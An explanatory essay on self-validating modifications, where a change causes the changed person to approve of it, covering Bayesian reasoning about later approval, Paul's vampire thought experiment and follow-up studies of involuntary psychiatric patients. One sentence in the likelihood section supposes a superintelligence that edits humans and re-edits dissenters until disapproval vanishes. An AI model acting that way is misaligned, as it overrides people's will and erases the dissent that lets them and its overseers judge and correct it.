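# Self-validating modification: when a change makes people approve of having been changed

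## Why later approval can fail as evidence

A self-validating modification is a change to a person that itself causes the person to approve of it, whether or not the change was good. This is an old problem in the ethics of paternalism (interfering with people for their own benefit), and it also comes up in psychiatry, in debates about religious conversion and disability, and recently in arguments about AI. A circus story shows how it arises. In 1962 the American journalist A. J. Liebling described an old clown, one of the last of the Fratellini family, explaining on television why France had so few good young clowns. When he was a child, the clown said, "my father, bless him, broke my legs", so that he would walk comically, as a clown should. He added that some people now disapproved of that sort of thing.

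In *Transforming Others* (2015), the philosopher Dana Howard asks whether such a father could justify the act in advance by predicting his son's gratitude. Her intuitive answer is that he obviously could not. The clown's word would normally carry a good deal of weight, since he had lived with his legs for a lifetime and nobody knew better how that life had gone. But his father's act also helped make him a man who prizes a clown's walk, so he might have blessed his father just as warmly if the act had been a disaster for him by every other measure.

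A modification is any change to a person's desires, values, beliefs or capacities caused by an intervention, whether by a parent, a doctor, a cult or the person herself. Later approval is any favourable attitude she has to the change afterwards, whether gladness, gratitude, satisfaction or endorsement. The earlier self and the later self are the person before and after the change, treated as two judges who may disagree. The unaltered counterpart is the person she would have become without the modification. The clown's unaltered counterpart is a man who grew up with sound legs, and he can't be interviewed because he never existed. Each of the three has a standpoint, which is the values and knowledge they would use to judge the modification.

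### Evidence and permission

People sometimes offer later approval as evidence that a change was good. They also sometimes claim that it makes the change permissible, so that the person changed has no complaint against whoever carried it out.

People can be glad of a result and still have a complaint about how it came about. Howard imagines a parent who takes a child's modest college fund to the slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money and still think the parent had no business gambling it. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Eric Chwang (2009) describes a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river when, unknown to both of them, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled inside. The owner can be glad that things turned out this way and still demand payment for the soaked belongings. A complaint also need not show that anyone did wrong. The Victorian Web's *Weak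 Paternalism*, a chapter on interfering with people whose judgement is impaired, considers a person who condemns others for stopping him from crossing an unsafe bridge. According to the chapter, the interference was still justified, so long as they did not know at the time that he would refuse.

Permission ordinarily comes from consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* calls it a legitimacy requirement, meaning that certain intrusions on a capable adult are impermissible without adequately informed consent. Subsequent consent is consent that a person gives after an intervention and that is claimed to make the intervention permissible. Chwang defends the idea, while Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, doubts that subsequent consent can keep consent valid once a person has tried to revoke it. Chwang also insists that subsequent consent is different from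 gladness. For him, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and a person can do that without having wanted the intervention.

We can set aside whether the clown's father had permission and ask whether the clown's gratitude is any reason to think that breaking his legs was good for him.

### The likelihood argument

An observation counts in favour of a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes this exact. Let *G* stand for "the change was good", *B* for "the change was bad" and *A* for "the person approves afterwards". Then

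$$P(G \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(A \mid G)\,P(G) + P(A \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

*P(A | G)* is the probability that the person approves if the change was good, and *P(A | B)* is the probability if it was bad. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely sets *P(G)* and *P(B)* to 0.5. The percentages that follow are illustrative.

If 90% of people approve after a good change and 30% approve after a bad one, approval raises an observer's probability that the change was good from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Testimony usually works this way. Diners tend to praise a restaurant when the food was good, and a few praise it even when the food was bad.

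Now suppose that the change produces approval in 99% of cases, whether it is good or bad. The two terms in the denominator are equal, so the probability that the change was good stays at 50%. The observer learns nothing from the approval, even if the person is sincere, articulate and well informed about everything else. An observer who does not know how the change works will keep using rates like the 90% and 30% in the restaurant example, which is one reason the approval looks so much like proof.

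Most real cases probably fall between these two. Suppose the change pushes people towards approval without guaranteeing it, so that 95% approve after a good change and 80% after a bad one. Approval then raises the probability that the change was good from 50% to only 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.4), or about 54%. Disapproval is much stronger evidence, because only 5% disapprove after a good change, against 20% after a bad one. One person's disapproval therefore lowers the probability from 50% to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.1), or 20%.

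| Approve after a good change | Approve after a bad change | Chance it was good, given approval | Chance it was good, given disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 80% | about 54% | 20% |
| 99% | 98% | about 50% | about 33% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |

Disapproval is stronger evidence than approval here because Bayes' rule works on ratios. The gap between 95% and 80% approval is the same fifteen points as the gap between 5% and 20% disapproval. But approval is only about 1.2 times as likely after a good change as after a bad one, while disapproval is four times as likely after a bad change as after a good one. The revised probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, must also average to the 50% the observer started with. Since seven people in eight approve overall, each approval can move the estimate only slightly, and the rare disapproval must move it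 much further in the other direction.

Dissent is evidence against a change only if it is more common after bad changes than after good ones. If a drug that installs approval fails at random in one patient out of a hundred, the resulting dissent is evidence about the drug's reliability but not about whether it was good for anybody. An intervener can also deliberately eliminate dissent by repeating the procedure on each dissenter until the dissent stops, as in the argument about a superintelligence that edits humans. Approval then reaches 100% after good and bad changes alike.

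The argument assumes that "good" means more than "approved of later". Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, points out that someone who equates well-being with satisfied desires would disagree, because on that view a choice can be right simply because the person will have satisfied desires. Harman herself treats later gladness as a sign that a choice was right, but one that can mislead. She describes a drug that warps a person's perceptions so that she makes terrible, harmful choices while feeling happy with them and glad that she took it. Anyone who thinks taking the drug is a bad choice already accepts that people can approve of something that wasn't good.

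### What pushes approval up after a bad change

According to Harman, being glad of a change doesn't show that it was right if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from love for someone, or comes from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The first two are faults in the later self, but the other two need not be, and they make the problem harder than the drug example suggests.

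Harman's example is a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad that she did, and Harman thinks this gladness will be entirely reasonable. If she waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad that she waited. She is almost certain to be glad either way, so her future gladness is no guide to which she should choose, and Harman thinks she clearly should wait. Comparing how glad she would be in each case does not solve the problem. Harman imagines a mother, Mary, who can barely support her four children and knows that a fifth would leave them all considerably worse off. Mary would be more intensely glad of the fifth child than of her own prudence, because love stirs more passion than prudence does. In a later paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman discusses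 the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they consult their gladness that their children exist.

Shrinking someone's options has a similar effect. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options, as when the fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Howard, following the social theorist Jon Elster, uses the idea against the Fratellini father without assuming that a comic walk is worse than a plain one. The father must concede that broken legs narrow what his son can become, because that is why he breaks them. So when he predicts that his son will be glad, he cannot tell whether the boy will really love clowning or will just have adjusted to the only life left to him.

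Some changes also alter the standard by which a person judges them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and also changes her core preferences. Paul's *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) uses frontal lobotomy to illustrate the danger. Even if everyone who had had a lobotomy seemed happy and content, and experts predicted the same for the next patient, nobody would think this a good reason to have the operation. Paul argues that if the experience itself makes a person happy to have had it, there is no independent way to evaluate whether it was right for her.

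Harman treats later gladness about a choice as a good reason for it by default. If she is glad today that she worked on a paper last night, that is because the work was worth doing, which is also why she should have done it. Howard thinks that gladness alone is never a reason, even in cases this ordinary, because it doesn't show how the alternatives would have turned out. She might have been just as glad after an evening with an old friend. In the terms of Bayes' rule, Harman holds that the approval rate after a bad choice is usually low, while Howard thinks no one should assume this without checking. Harman's default seems safe enough for everyday choices, but Howard's caution fits modifications better, since the intervention may have raised the rate at which people approve of a bad choice.

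### Why causing the approval is not enough to discredit it

Approval can still be evidence that a change was good even if the change caused that approval. A child who hates her reading lessons may grow into an adult who is very glad of them. The lessons caused the gladness, and without them she might never have wanted books at all, but hardly anyone takes this as a reason to doubt that learning to read was good for her.

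Howard reaches the same difficulty through an example from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist's treatment replaces one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. The psychiatrist says the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her. Howard agrees that this is no justification, because "causal stories are not justifying". But she thinks Rawls dismisses the patient's later endorsement too quickly, since every value has a causal story, and parents and teachers routinely shape children's values without asking them.

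The rule may also be too weak. Harman considers a version, raised by Caspar Hare, on which a fact that depends on one's doing something cannot justify doing it. She replies that there may be choices people ought to make but would regret making and would be glad to have refused. They would then prefer refusing whichever choice they made, so the rule would not exclude that preference, even though it would be a bad guide. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist.

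Chwang instead considers how the approval arose. A mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting afterwards bypasses their rational faculties, while ordinary child-rearing mostly does not. This is close to what philosophers call a historical condition, which counts a desire as a person's own only if she acquired it in an acceptable way. Chwang admits that he leaves the acceptable ways "nebulous". A small child can't reason much yet, so her first lessons also largely bypass reasoning, and a sufficiently thorough modification could supply fluent reasons along with the approval.

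The likelihood argument partly solves this problem. Reading lessons make a child glad mostly because she learns to read. If they had left her unable to read and afraid of school, she would probably not be glad of them, so the approval rate after a bad outcome is low even though the lessons cause the approval. The scientist's procedure produces approval without depending on a good outcome. Howard adds that predicted gladness counts for more when the person would also have regretted the alternative. An adult who never learned to read may well wish that he had, whereas the clown, if left unaltered, would on Howard's account reasonably be glad of his healthy legs.

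Still, the reader's approval does not settle whether she is better off. If literacy had taken away something that only non-readers can appreciate, such as a way of remembering or attending to speech, she might never notice the loss, and her approval would be high regardless. Howard's check gives no answer when people would be glad on both paths, and Howard warns that this does not make the two options equally good.

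### Four questions for any case

No general method can distinguish good modifications from bad ones by approval alone, but an evaluator can ask the following questions in each case.

1. What caused the approval? It may have come through results that other people can inspect, as a reader can show that she reads, or the intervention may have produced it directly.

2. Could it have failed to appear? If nobody ever disapproves, an observer needs to know whether that is because the change is good or because disapproval has become impossible, or unsafe to voice.

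3. Can the change be undone? A person who returns to her former condition can report on both, and if she withdraws her approval on returning, the modification was probably sustaining it. The clown's father chose something that allowed no such test.

4. Did an earlier self exist to object? Chwang holds that what a person thought before the brainwashing surely counts for more than what she thinks after it. Children whose parents raise them in a cult have no such prior opinion to set against the later one. They grew into their consent and, as he puts it, "never had the chance to dissent".

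## L. A. Paul's vampires, who all recommend becoming a vampire

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines someone who gets a single chance to become a vampire. The change would take one painless bite and be irreversible. She would gain immortal strength and speed and intense new sensations, but she would have to drink blood and avoid sunlight. All her friends, whose lives and interests used to be much like hers, have already become vampires, and all of them urge her to do the same. They say things like "I'd never go back, even if I could." When she asks what is so good about it, they can't explain, because they think only a vampire can know.

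Paul finds it suspect to rely on the vampires' word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Most people would normally trust witnesses like these, who all agree, know the person deciding well, and have lived both as humans and as vampires. The psychologist Paul Bloom (2019), in *Arguing with the Vampire*, quotes a later passage of L. A. Paul's book that makes the problem worse. A vegetarian neighbour who practised Buddhism and hot yoga now says that she loves being a vampire too, although a vampire bit her against her will.

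If every vampire had volunteered, their enthusiasm might only show that people who want to be vampires tend to enjoy it. That can't explain the neighbour, who opposed becoming a vampire and now recommends it. Either being a vampire is so good that even an opponent comes to approve of it, or the bite makes anyone love being a vampire. She would say the same thing in both cases, so we can't tell from her testimony which is true.

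### Why expected value gives no answer

Paul uses the vampires to illustrate transformative experience. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), her summary of the book, she distinguishes epistemic transformation, which is gaining new knowledge of what something is like, from personal transformation, which is a change in core preferences. Tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit, is usually only epistemically transformative, because the eater learns what it tastes like but her core preferences stay the same. Becoming a vampire is transformative in both ways, and Paul thinks that having a first child can be too.

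Each part causes trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value:

$$EV(\text{option}) = \sum_i P(\text{outcome}_i) \times V(\text{outcome}_i)$$

For each outcome of an option, *P* is its probability and *V* is its value to the person choosing. A gambler with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 has an expected gain of $2.50, because 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = 2.5.

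The epistemic part prevents the human from assigning a value to *V*. Paul assumes that the human wants to choose by what her life would be like, and she can't know what a vampire's life is like. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty. A gambler knows what winning is worth but not whether he will win, whereas the human might be certain that the bite will work and still have no value to assign to the life that follows. She could consider every value it might have, but Paul thinks this would only replace the missing value with massive uncertainty.

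The personal part would still be a problem even if somebody could fill in all the values. Suppose they are as follows, using invented numbers and treating the two sets of preferences as if they shared a scale.

| | Life as a human | Life as a vampire |
|---|---|---|
| Valued with her human preferences | 7 | 2 |
| Valued with her vampire preferences | 1 | 9 |

She should refuse according to the preferences in the first row and accept according to those in the second, and the formula doesn't specify which row to use. She would approve of either choice afterwards, since refusing would leave her with the first set of preferences and accepting would give her the second. In *Vampires and life decisions*, a short essay for Oxford University Press, Paul asks which of the two views should determine who the person becomes.

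In her talk, Paul asks the same question about a person who doesn't want children and loves her life as it is. Suppose all the research shows that she would value parenthood very highly once she became a parent. If rationality means maximising value, she seems rationally required to give up her present self in favour of a future one. Paul thinks this would be a kind of self-alienation.

### Bloom's case for listening to the vampires

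Bloom's article appeared in a symposium on Paul's book in the journal *Rivista internazionale di filosofia e psicologia*. It is a dialogue, set in Singapore, between a narrator who has read Paul and a friend who is a vampire. The vampire argues for trusting testimony and data. She has talked to hundreds of vampires, and none has any regrets. Some of her arguments come from an earlier debate between Bloom and Paul.

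The narrator says he would hate to love drinking blood. He compares himself to the lawyer Clarence Darrow, who was glad he didn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hated it. The vampire reminds him that this is a joke, since Darrow would enjoy eating spinach if he came to like it. Similarly, being bored by jazz is not in itself a reason to refuse a course that would teach someone to love it.

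This seems right to me for spinach and jazz. The narrator then gives a better reason. He thinks treating people as food is wrong and doesn't want to stop thinking so. Anyone who believes a moral view is correct has a reason to keep it, even if he would live happily without it. But this objection depends on Bloom changing the story so that vampires bite people. The friends in Paul's chapter drink the blood of cows and chickens.

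The conversation moves on to parenthood, where there is much more evidence. In one well-known study that Bloom cites, about 900 employed women recalled each day's activities and rated how happy they had been during them. They enjoyed time with their children less than watching television, shopping or preparing food. Another study, covering 22 countries, found that parents were happier than childless people in Norway and Hungary but less happy in Australia, Great Britain and, by the widest margin, the United States. Policies such as paid parental leave accounted for some of the variation. Parents also report more meaning in their lives than non-parents do.

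Bloom and Paul disagree about what a person should do with such findings. Paul gives the example of Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of data to the contrary. Paul calls this "bizarre" and thinks Sally gives up her autonomy to be rational. The data describe an average for other people, and Sally wants to know what being a mother would be like for her. Bloom's vampire replies that Sally would be foolish to refuse antibiotics because everything known about them comes from other people. The vampire adds that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, so data from others matter most when someone can't imagine the experience for herself.

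Krister Bykvist (2015), in a review also titled *Transformative Experience*, sides with Bloom about Sally. If she wants a child because she expects to be happier, then evidence that she won't be is relevant to her own goal, and she can use it without giving anyone else control of her life. He also doubts that she needs to know what motherhood is like. If an experience has value for her because she will like it, she only needs evidence about whether she will like it.

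Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, likewise argue that people can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience. In their mystery box example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, everyone who looks inside has a positive experience, but nobody can say what it is like. It seems perfectly rational to look.

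Some critics go further and say that people can know roughly what parenthood is like beforehand, for instance by looking after a much younger sibling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that someone with enough such experience already knows what she would learn, so having a child would not be transformative for her. This reply is consistent with Paul's definition, but it leaves open how many first-time parents face the problem she describes.

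The statistics also have limits. The encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss that an average may not apply to an individual. Suppose 50% of people find childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't take 50% as her own chance, and with parenthood she may not know which group she belongs to. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, points out that people can't strictly choose to have a child, only to try, so data on parents alone don't describe the results of that choice. But these are reasons to collect better data, and poor data is still usually better than none.

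I think the critics are mostly right about the epistemic part. A person can have good evidence that she will enjoy an experience without knowing what it is like. But if looking inside the mystery box might also change what people count as a positive experience, the unanimous reports have the same weakness as the vampires' reports, and adding more of them doesn't help. Bykvist also concludes that the difficulty lies more in the change to a person's deepest values than in her ignorance of what the new life is like.

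The parenthood studies give better evidence than the vampires' reports because parents rate particular activities. A mother who is glad she had her children can still report that she enjoyed Tuesday's shopping more than Tuesday's bath time. Her gladness hasn't raised all her answers, so the daily ratings give researchers a partial check on it. The ratings can't establish how much enjoyment the added meaning is worth, and she may weigh that differently once she has a child.

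Bloom ends with an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt. People who were undecided about a major change, such as leaving a job or a partner, flipped a virtual coin on a website, more than 20,000 times in total. Those who got heads were more likely to make the change, and they later reported being happier than those who got tails. Because the coin assigned people at random, the result can't be due to some people being naturally keener on change. But a randomised trial of the vampire's bite would also find the bitten group happier. Randomisation shows that the change caused the reports, which nobody doubts in the vampires' case. Bloom's vampire suspects that people justify what they do more than what they fail to do, which could explain some of the happiness that Levitt found.

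### Testing the lobotomy comparison

In her reply to Bloom, Paul accepts that expert testimony can supply the missing value in the calculation. An expert could truthfully tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains sight, even though this wouldn't teach him what green looks like. She objects that the vampires' testimony applies only to people like the chooser who have already become vampires, which the chooser has not. She gives the example of a lobotomy that leaves everyone content.

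The lobotomy works as a counterexample to relying on contentment and forecasts alone. Paul cites no clinical evidence that lobotomy patients were content, but the argument doesn't need any, because it is only about what we should think if they were.

The comparison with vampires is weaker. People reject the lobotomy because they know, whatever the patients say, that it destroys brain tissue and takes away abilities. This independent evidence is why the example seems so obvious. Paul's vampires gain abilities, and a human could check some of them by timing a vampire over a hundred metres or testing her eyesight in the dark.

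A lobotomy may also damage the abilities a patient needs to judge it. Bloom's vampire can still argue, and she usually wins. She remembers being human and admits that she misses the hot sun and the taste of real food. I find this more persuasive than the contentment of her hundreds of friends, because it shows that the bite hasn't made her approve of everything about her new life.

But gaining abilities doesn't make a vampire's overall approval better evidence. Suppose an operation doubles patients' memories and also makes them all delighted to have had it. Memory tests would confirm the improvement, but the patients' delight wouldn't, since they would be just as delighted if the surgeon had mistakenly halved their memories. As with the reader and literacy, a vampire may also not notice what she has lost, such as her horror of drinking blood. Outsiders can list what she gained and lost, but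 they need some set of preferences to decide whether the exchange was worth it, and Paul's objection still applies to that decision.

*Uncomfortable Decisions*, a later chapter by Bloom and Paul, applies the problem to careers. Someone who becomes a dentist will come to care about different things from someone who becomes a pianist, and each may be glad not to have become the other. Suppose a person would rate her happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist, but would find her life much more satisfying as a pianist. Paul worries that if she chooses the career with the higher number, she can't tell whether that choice satisfies her current preferences or merely replaces them.

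Bloom accepts that choices change how people evaluate the results. People who choose between two things they value about equally tend to like the chosen one more afterwards, even if they chose blind. But he and Paul agree that this happens with cookies as well as careers, so nearly every choice produces some approval of itself. Objecting to every change that does this would rule out almost every choice. The vampires differ from people choosing cookies mainly in how much of their approval might come from the change.

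Their remaining disagreement is partly about psychology. Paul thinks that people facing a major decision recognise, at some level, that it will change who they are, and want to be able to imagine the result. Bloom thinks that someone deciding whether to have a child wants the life with the most happiness, purpose and meaning, and will be content with good data as long as the final choice is hers. More research could settle what people want, as both say, but not whether they are right to want it.

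### Choosing in order to find out

Paul leaves room for choosing transformative experiences, but proposes that people decide by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. As Bykvist explains it, the human values "discovering what it is like to be a vampire" instead of trying to value "being a vampire". The discovery can be worth something to her whether the life turns out well or badly, so she can value it now and compare it with staying human.

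This also means that she doesn't have to rely on her later approval, because she already has her reason when she decides, before the bite. Refusing can be just as rational. In her reply to Bloom, Paul says that people who decline parenthood may simply prefer to remain who they are, even if they would be happier as parents. She quotes the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy. On this view, nobody can accuse them of failing to see what is best for them.

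Bykvist objects that many normal people, himself included, don't care about this kind of discovery and don't seem irrational for that. If discovery were the only possible reason to make a transformative choice, such a person would have no reason to become a parent, however much they would love their children. Paul allows that people can choose rationally on other grounds, such as morality, but sets those grounds aside in framing the problem.

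Discovery is also a poor guide when both options are transformative, since the dentist and the pianist would each discover a new self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related criticism by the philosopher Agnes Callard, that valuing revelation for its own sake gives no way to value one revelation above another. Callard prefers to think of people as aspiring to values they only partly grasp, like a beginner who wants to learn to appreciate wine.

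The same weakness appears with harmful changes. Bloom's vampire says that when she was human, she tried LSD because other people described it positively, and avoided heroin because she had heard enough bad stories. Either drug would have taught her something new, so the value of discovery can't explain why she was right to treat them differently. A lobotomy would also produce a new self to discover. Paul can reject it, since she thinks people should consider science and the advice of others before they choose. But then the evidence of harm rules out the lobotomy, and discovery helps only with the options that remain.

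The encyclopedia also discusses another complaint about the parenthood case, that having a child to find out what it is like seems to leave out concern for the child. Paul might answer that choosing parenthood for one's own happiness has the same moral defect, so the problem isn't special to her view. That seems fair, although it doesn't make curiosity a good reason to have a child.

### When someone else does the biting

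Paul's proposal is advice for someone making a choice, and the neighbour who practised hot yoga had no choice. She may have discovered a new self, but she had not wanted to, and the vampire who bit her can't want it for her. Nor can he cite her present enthusiasm instead, because Paul's proposal was meant to avoid relying on that kind of testimony.

Bloom touches on this near the end of the dialogue, when the vampire and the narrator are walking through a secluded alley. She assures him that she won't transform him against his will, then adds that if she did, "you would thank me for it later", and laughs. She is probably right, but he still has good reason to be nervous.

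The proposal does offer a reason why the bite was wrong. In her reply to Bloom, Paul says that experts and other people shouldn't decide for someone what kind of person to be. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, turns this into a moral duty not to interfere when others choose to undergo transformative experiences and so to make themselves. Biting the neighbour interfered with her more directly than talking her out of a choice would have, since it made the choice for her.

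Such a duty is harder to apply to people who can't yet choose. The encyclopedia's example is a deaf child whose parents must decide about a cochlear implant, a device that gives access to sound. Surgeons usually need to fit it before age three for it to work well, so waiting until the child can decide is itself a decision. The child has no settled preferences for the parents to follow, and the parents' curiosity about who the child might become would be a strange reason for surgery.

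The neighbour did have settled preferences, and she can complain that the bite overrode them. She could love being a vampire and still say that she had a right to refuse. But the bite may have changed what she resents as well as what she enjoys, so if she no longer complains, that doesn't show that her earlier self would have stopped objecting.

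## Patients treated against their will who are later glad

When a doctor or a court commits a person with a mental illness to hospital against her will, the staff try to change how she thinks, and defenders of the practice often justify it by what she will think once treatment has worked. In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone used the name "thank you" theory for the idea that a patient who objects to treatment will later see that she needed it, and may be grateful that clinicians overrode her. *Coercion in psychiatric care* (2010), an overview of the subject, reports that clinicians widely believe this.

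Nobody can interview a vampire, but researchers can find former patients and ask them.

### Asking patients again

The first studies of whether these patients changed their minds were open to bias. In 1983 Kane and colleagues interviewed 75 involuntary patients and, before discharge, re-interviewed 35 who had objected strongly. These patients had become more favourable, but people chosen for their strong opinions tend to give milder ones the second time anyway. In 1988 Beck and Golowka interviewed 104 state hospital patients and reached 60 again at discharge, but patients who had done well were more likely to be among the 60.

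*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner and colleagues, 1999) describes both studies and reports a larger one. Researchers asked 433 patients at two university hospitals, in Pennsylvania and Virginia, whether they believed they needed to be there. They asked within two days of admission, and about a third of the patients were involuntary. A few weeks after discharge, the researchers interviewed 62% of the 433 again. By then the patients were at home and under no legal compulsion, and the interviewers told them that they were not clinical staff and would keep the answers confidential. These conditions matter because a patient who fears being sent back has a reason to sound pleased.

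Of the 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it. Of the 198 who had said they did need it, nine (5%) changed their minds. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the second group was three times as large. But if patients had simply answered inconsistently, about as many would have switched one way as the other. Since 33 switched one way and only nine the other, opinion did shift.

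The 52% also includes people who entered hospital voluntarily despite thinking they didn't need to. The theory is mainly about committed patients who thought they didn't need to be in hospital, and 61% of them still thought so at the second interview.

Treatment might have made patients more cheerful about everything, including their admission. Gardner and colleagues checked this by asking again how much pressure patients had felt, how fairly they had been treated and how they had felt about being admitted. The answers hardly changed, and patients reported slightly more coercion and slightly less fairness than before. This is good evidence against a general improvement in outlook. It doesn't rule out another possibility the researchers raise, that some patients had doubted their objections all along and said so only once nobody was pressing them to go into hospital.

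The largest study, *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2010), covers 11 European countries. The researchers interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients within a week of admission and later asked them to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). One month after admission, 55% of the 1,809 patients they reached rated it above 5. At three months, 63% of 1,613 did.

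The approval rate could have been anywhere from about 44%, if everyone who dropped out by three months had disapproved, to about 74%, if they had all approved. The researchers had also initially interviewed only half of the eligible patients. The patients they lost were similar to those they kept, but the researchers compared only a few characteristics, such as age and diagnosis.

The 63% may include patients who never changed their minds, because some people whom the law classes as involuntary never objected much. In a Norwegian study, *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized* (2022), nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital.

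The Norwegian researchers also describe an English study with a longer follow-up. It began with 778 involuntary patients at 22 hospitals. A year later its researchers reached 396 of them, and only 40% of those thought their admission had been justified.

### Necessary, but not welcome

These researchers asked patients whether the admission was necessary, right or justified. Stone's theory is named after gratitude, which is a different attitude, and patients' answers differ quite sharply when researchers ask about both.

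In a South African study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023), about two thirds of involuntary patients at two hospitals thought at discharge that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third said they were pleased to have been admitted. So perhaps three in ten thought the admission was necessary but were not pleased about it.

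| Where | Whom researchers reached again | When | What they thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania and Virginia | 64 patients who had seen no need for hospital, some of them voluntary | A few weeks after discharge | 52% now saw a need |
| 11 European countries | 1,613 of 2,326 involuntary patients | Three months after admission | 63% thought it right |
| England | 396 of 778 involuntary patients | One year after admission | 40% thought it justified |
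| KwaZulu-Natal | Involuntary patients at two hospitals | At discharge | About two thirds saw a need, and over a third were pleased |

Gardner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Patients who had felt coerced at admission still felt they had been coerced, even if they now thought the hospital stay had been necessary. The researchers found little gratitude and suggest that "thank you" is a misleading name for the theory. They compare these patients to people who come out of an ordeal stronger or wiser but are not grateful to whoever forced it on them.

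Interviews help to explain the gap. Katsakou, who also worked on the European study, and her co-authors describe patients who believed that they had needed treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but who also thought that a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough. These patients may approve of getting treatment but disapprove of the commitment, so they can report only part of their opinion when asked a yes-or-no question about whether the admission was justified.

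Research on eating disorders is mixed. In *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026), many patients granted in retrospect that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, particularly for their nutrition, but they viewed it negatively overall. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (2026), a review, cites several papers in which young people expressed the kind of gratitude for coercive treatment that Stone described, especially if they had good relationships with their families and clinicians. Gratitude seems to depend a good deal on how people treat patients while overruling them.

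### What the approval is worth

Unlike Paul's vampires, patients disagree with one another, so forced treatment doesn't make everybody approve of it. But their approval is evidence that an admission was justified only if approval is rarer after mistaken admissions, and the follow-up studies report only the overall rate. Gardner and colleagues point out that clinicians make mistakes, so some patients who denied needing hospital may have been right, but the researchers had no way of identifying them. A better study would have independent reviewers pick out the mistaken admissions from the records, then ask those patients too whether they approve of having been treated.

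Without such a study, we have only indirect evidence. In *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (2009), Gareth Owen and colleagues studied patients at a London hospital who had lacked the capacity to make treatment decisions when admitted. Most of those who regained capacity later approved of their treatment, even if doctors had overridden their wishes. Those who didn't regain it were less likely to approve. We would expect this if approval followed from a good result.

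But doctors often judge capacity partly by whether a patient can appreciate that she is ill. A patient who keeps insisting that nothing was wrong may therefore be less likely to count as recovered, and the link between recovery and approval would hold partly by definition. The South African finding that patients with good insight were more often pleased has the same problem, since psychiatrists normally count recognising one's need for treatment as part of insight.

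The English researchers found that patients who had been functioning better at admission were less likely to think a year later that the admission had been justified. If those patients needed hospital less, their disapproval reflected a real difference in need. However, the severity of symptoms at admission didn't predict later approval in either the American or the European study.

The differences between countries are harder to reconcile with the idea that patients' approval shows how much they needed hospital. At three months, approval ranged from 46% to 86% across countries, and differences in the patients' diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances didn't explain the gap. Priebe and colleagues noticed that patients tended to be more favourable where the law protected them better, as in Slovakia and Germany, and less so in England. They regard this as speculative, and people in different countries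 may use rating scales differently. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016), which covers ten European countries, 58% of forcibly medicated patients approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the others. Patients who needed hospital equally would still have differed in their approval because of what staff did to them there.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that if a reasonable number of patients later approve, clinicians may have been right not to give too much weight to the original refusals. Later approval doesn't cancel a patient's refusal or mean that the patient wasn't coerced. He uses approval as evidence about a policy, which is more defensible than using it as evidence about one person. The argument still depends on what counts as a reasonable number, and some people will think 39% of committed objectors is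 too few.

### Consent that arrives late

Some philosophers have also wanted later approval to make the intervention permissible. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are making "a wager" that the child will eventually recognise the restrictions as wise. He presented this as a limit on parental power, since it means parents should impose only what the child will come to welcome. But a child can only recognise wisdom that was already there, so it seems that this wisdom justified the restrictions and the child's later opinion is evidence of it.

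Rosemary Carter applied the idea to adults in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). She defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for that person's own welfare, and she bases its justification on actual consent. Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979) quotes her conditions, which are met if the person explicitly consents beforehand or afterwards, or is disposed to consent afterwards once asked or given a relevant piece of information. The last option is broad, because someone can meet it without ever actually consenting.

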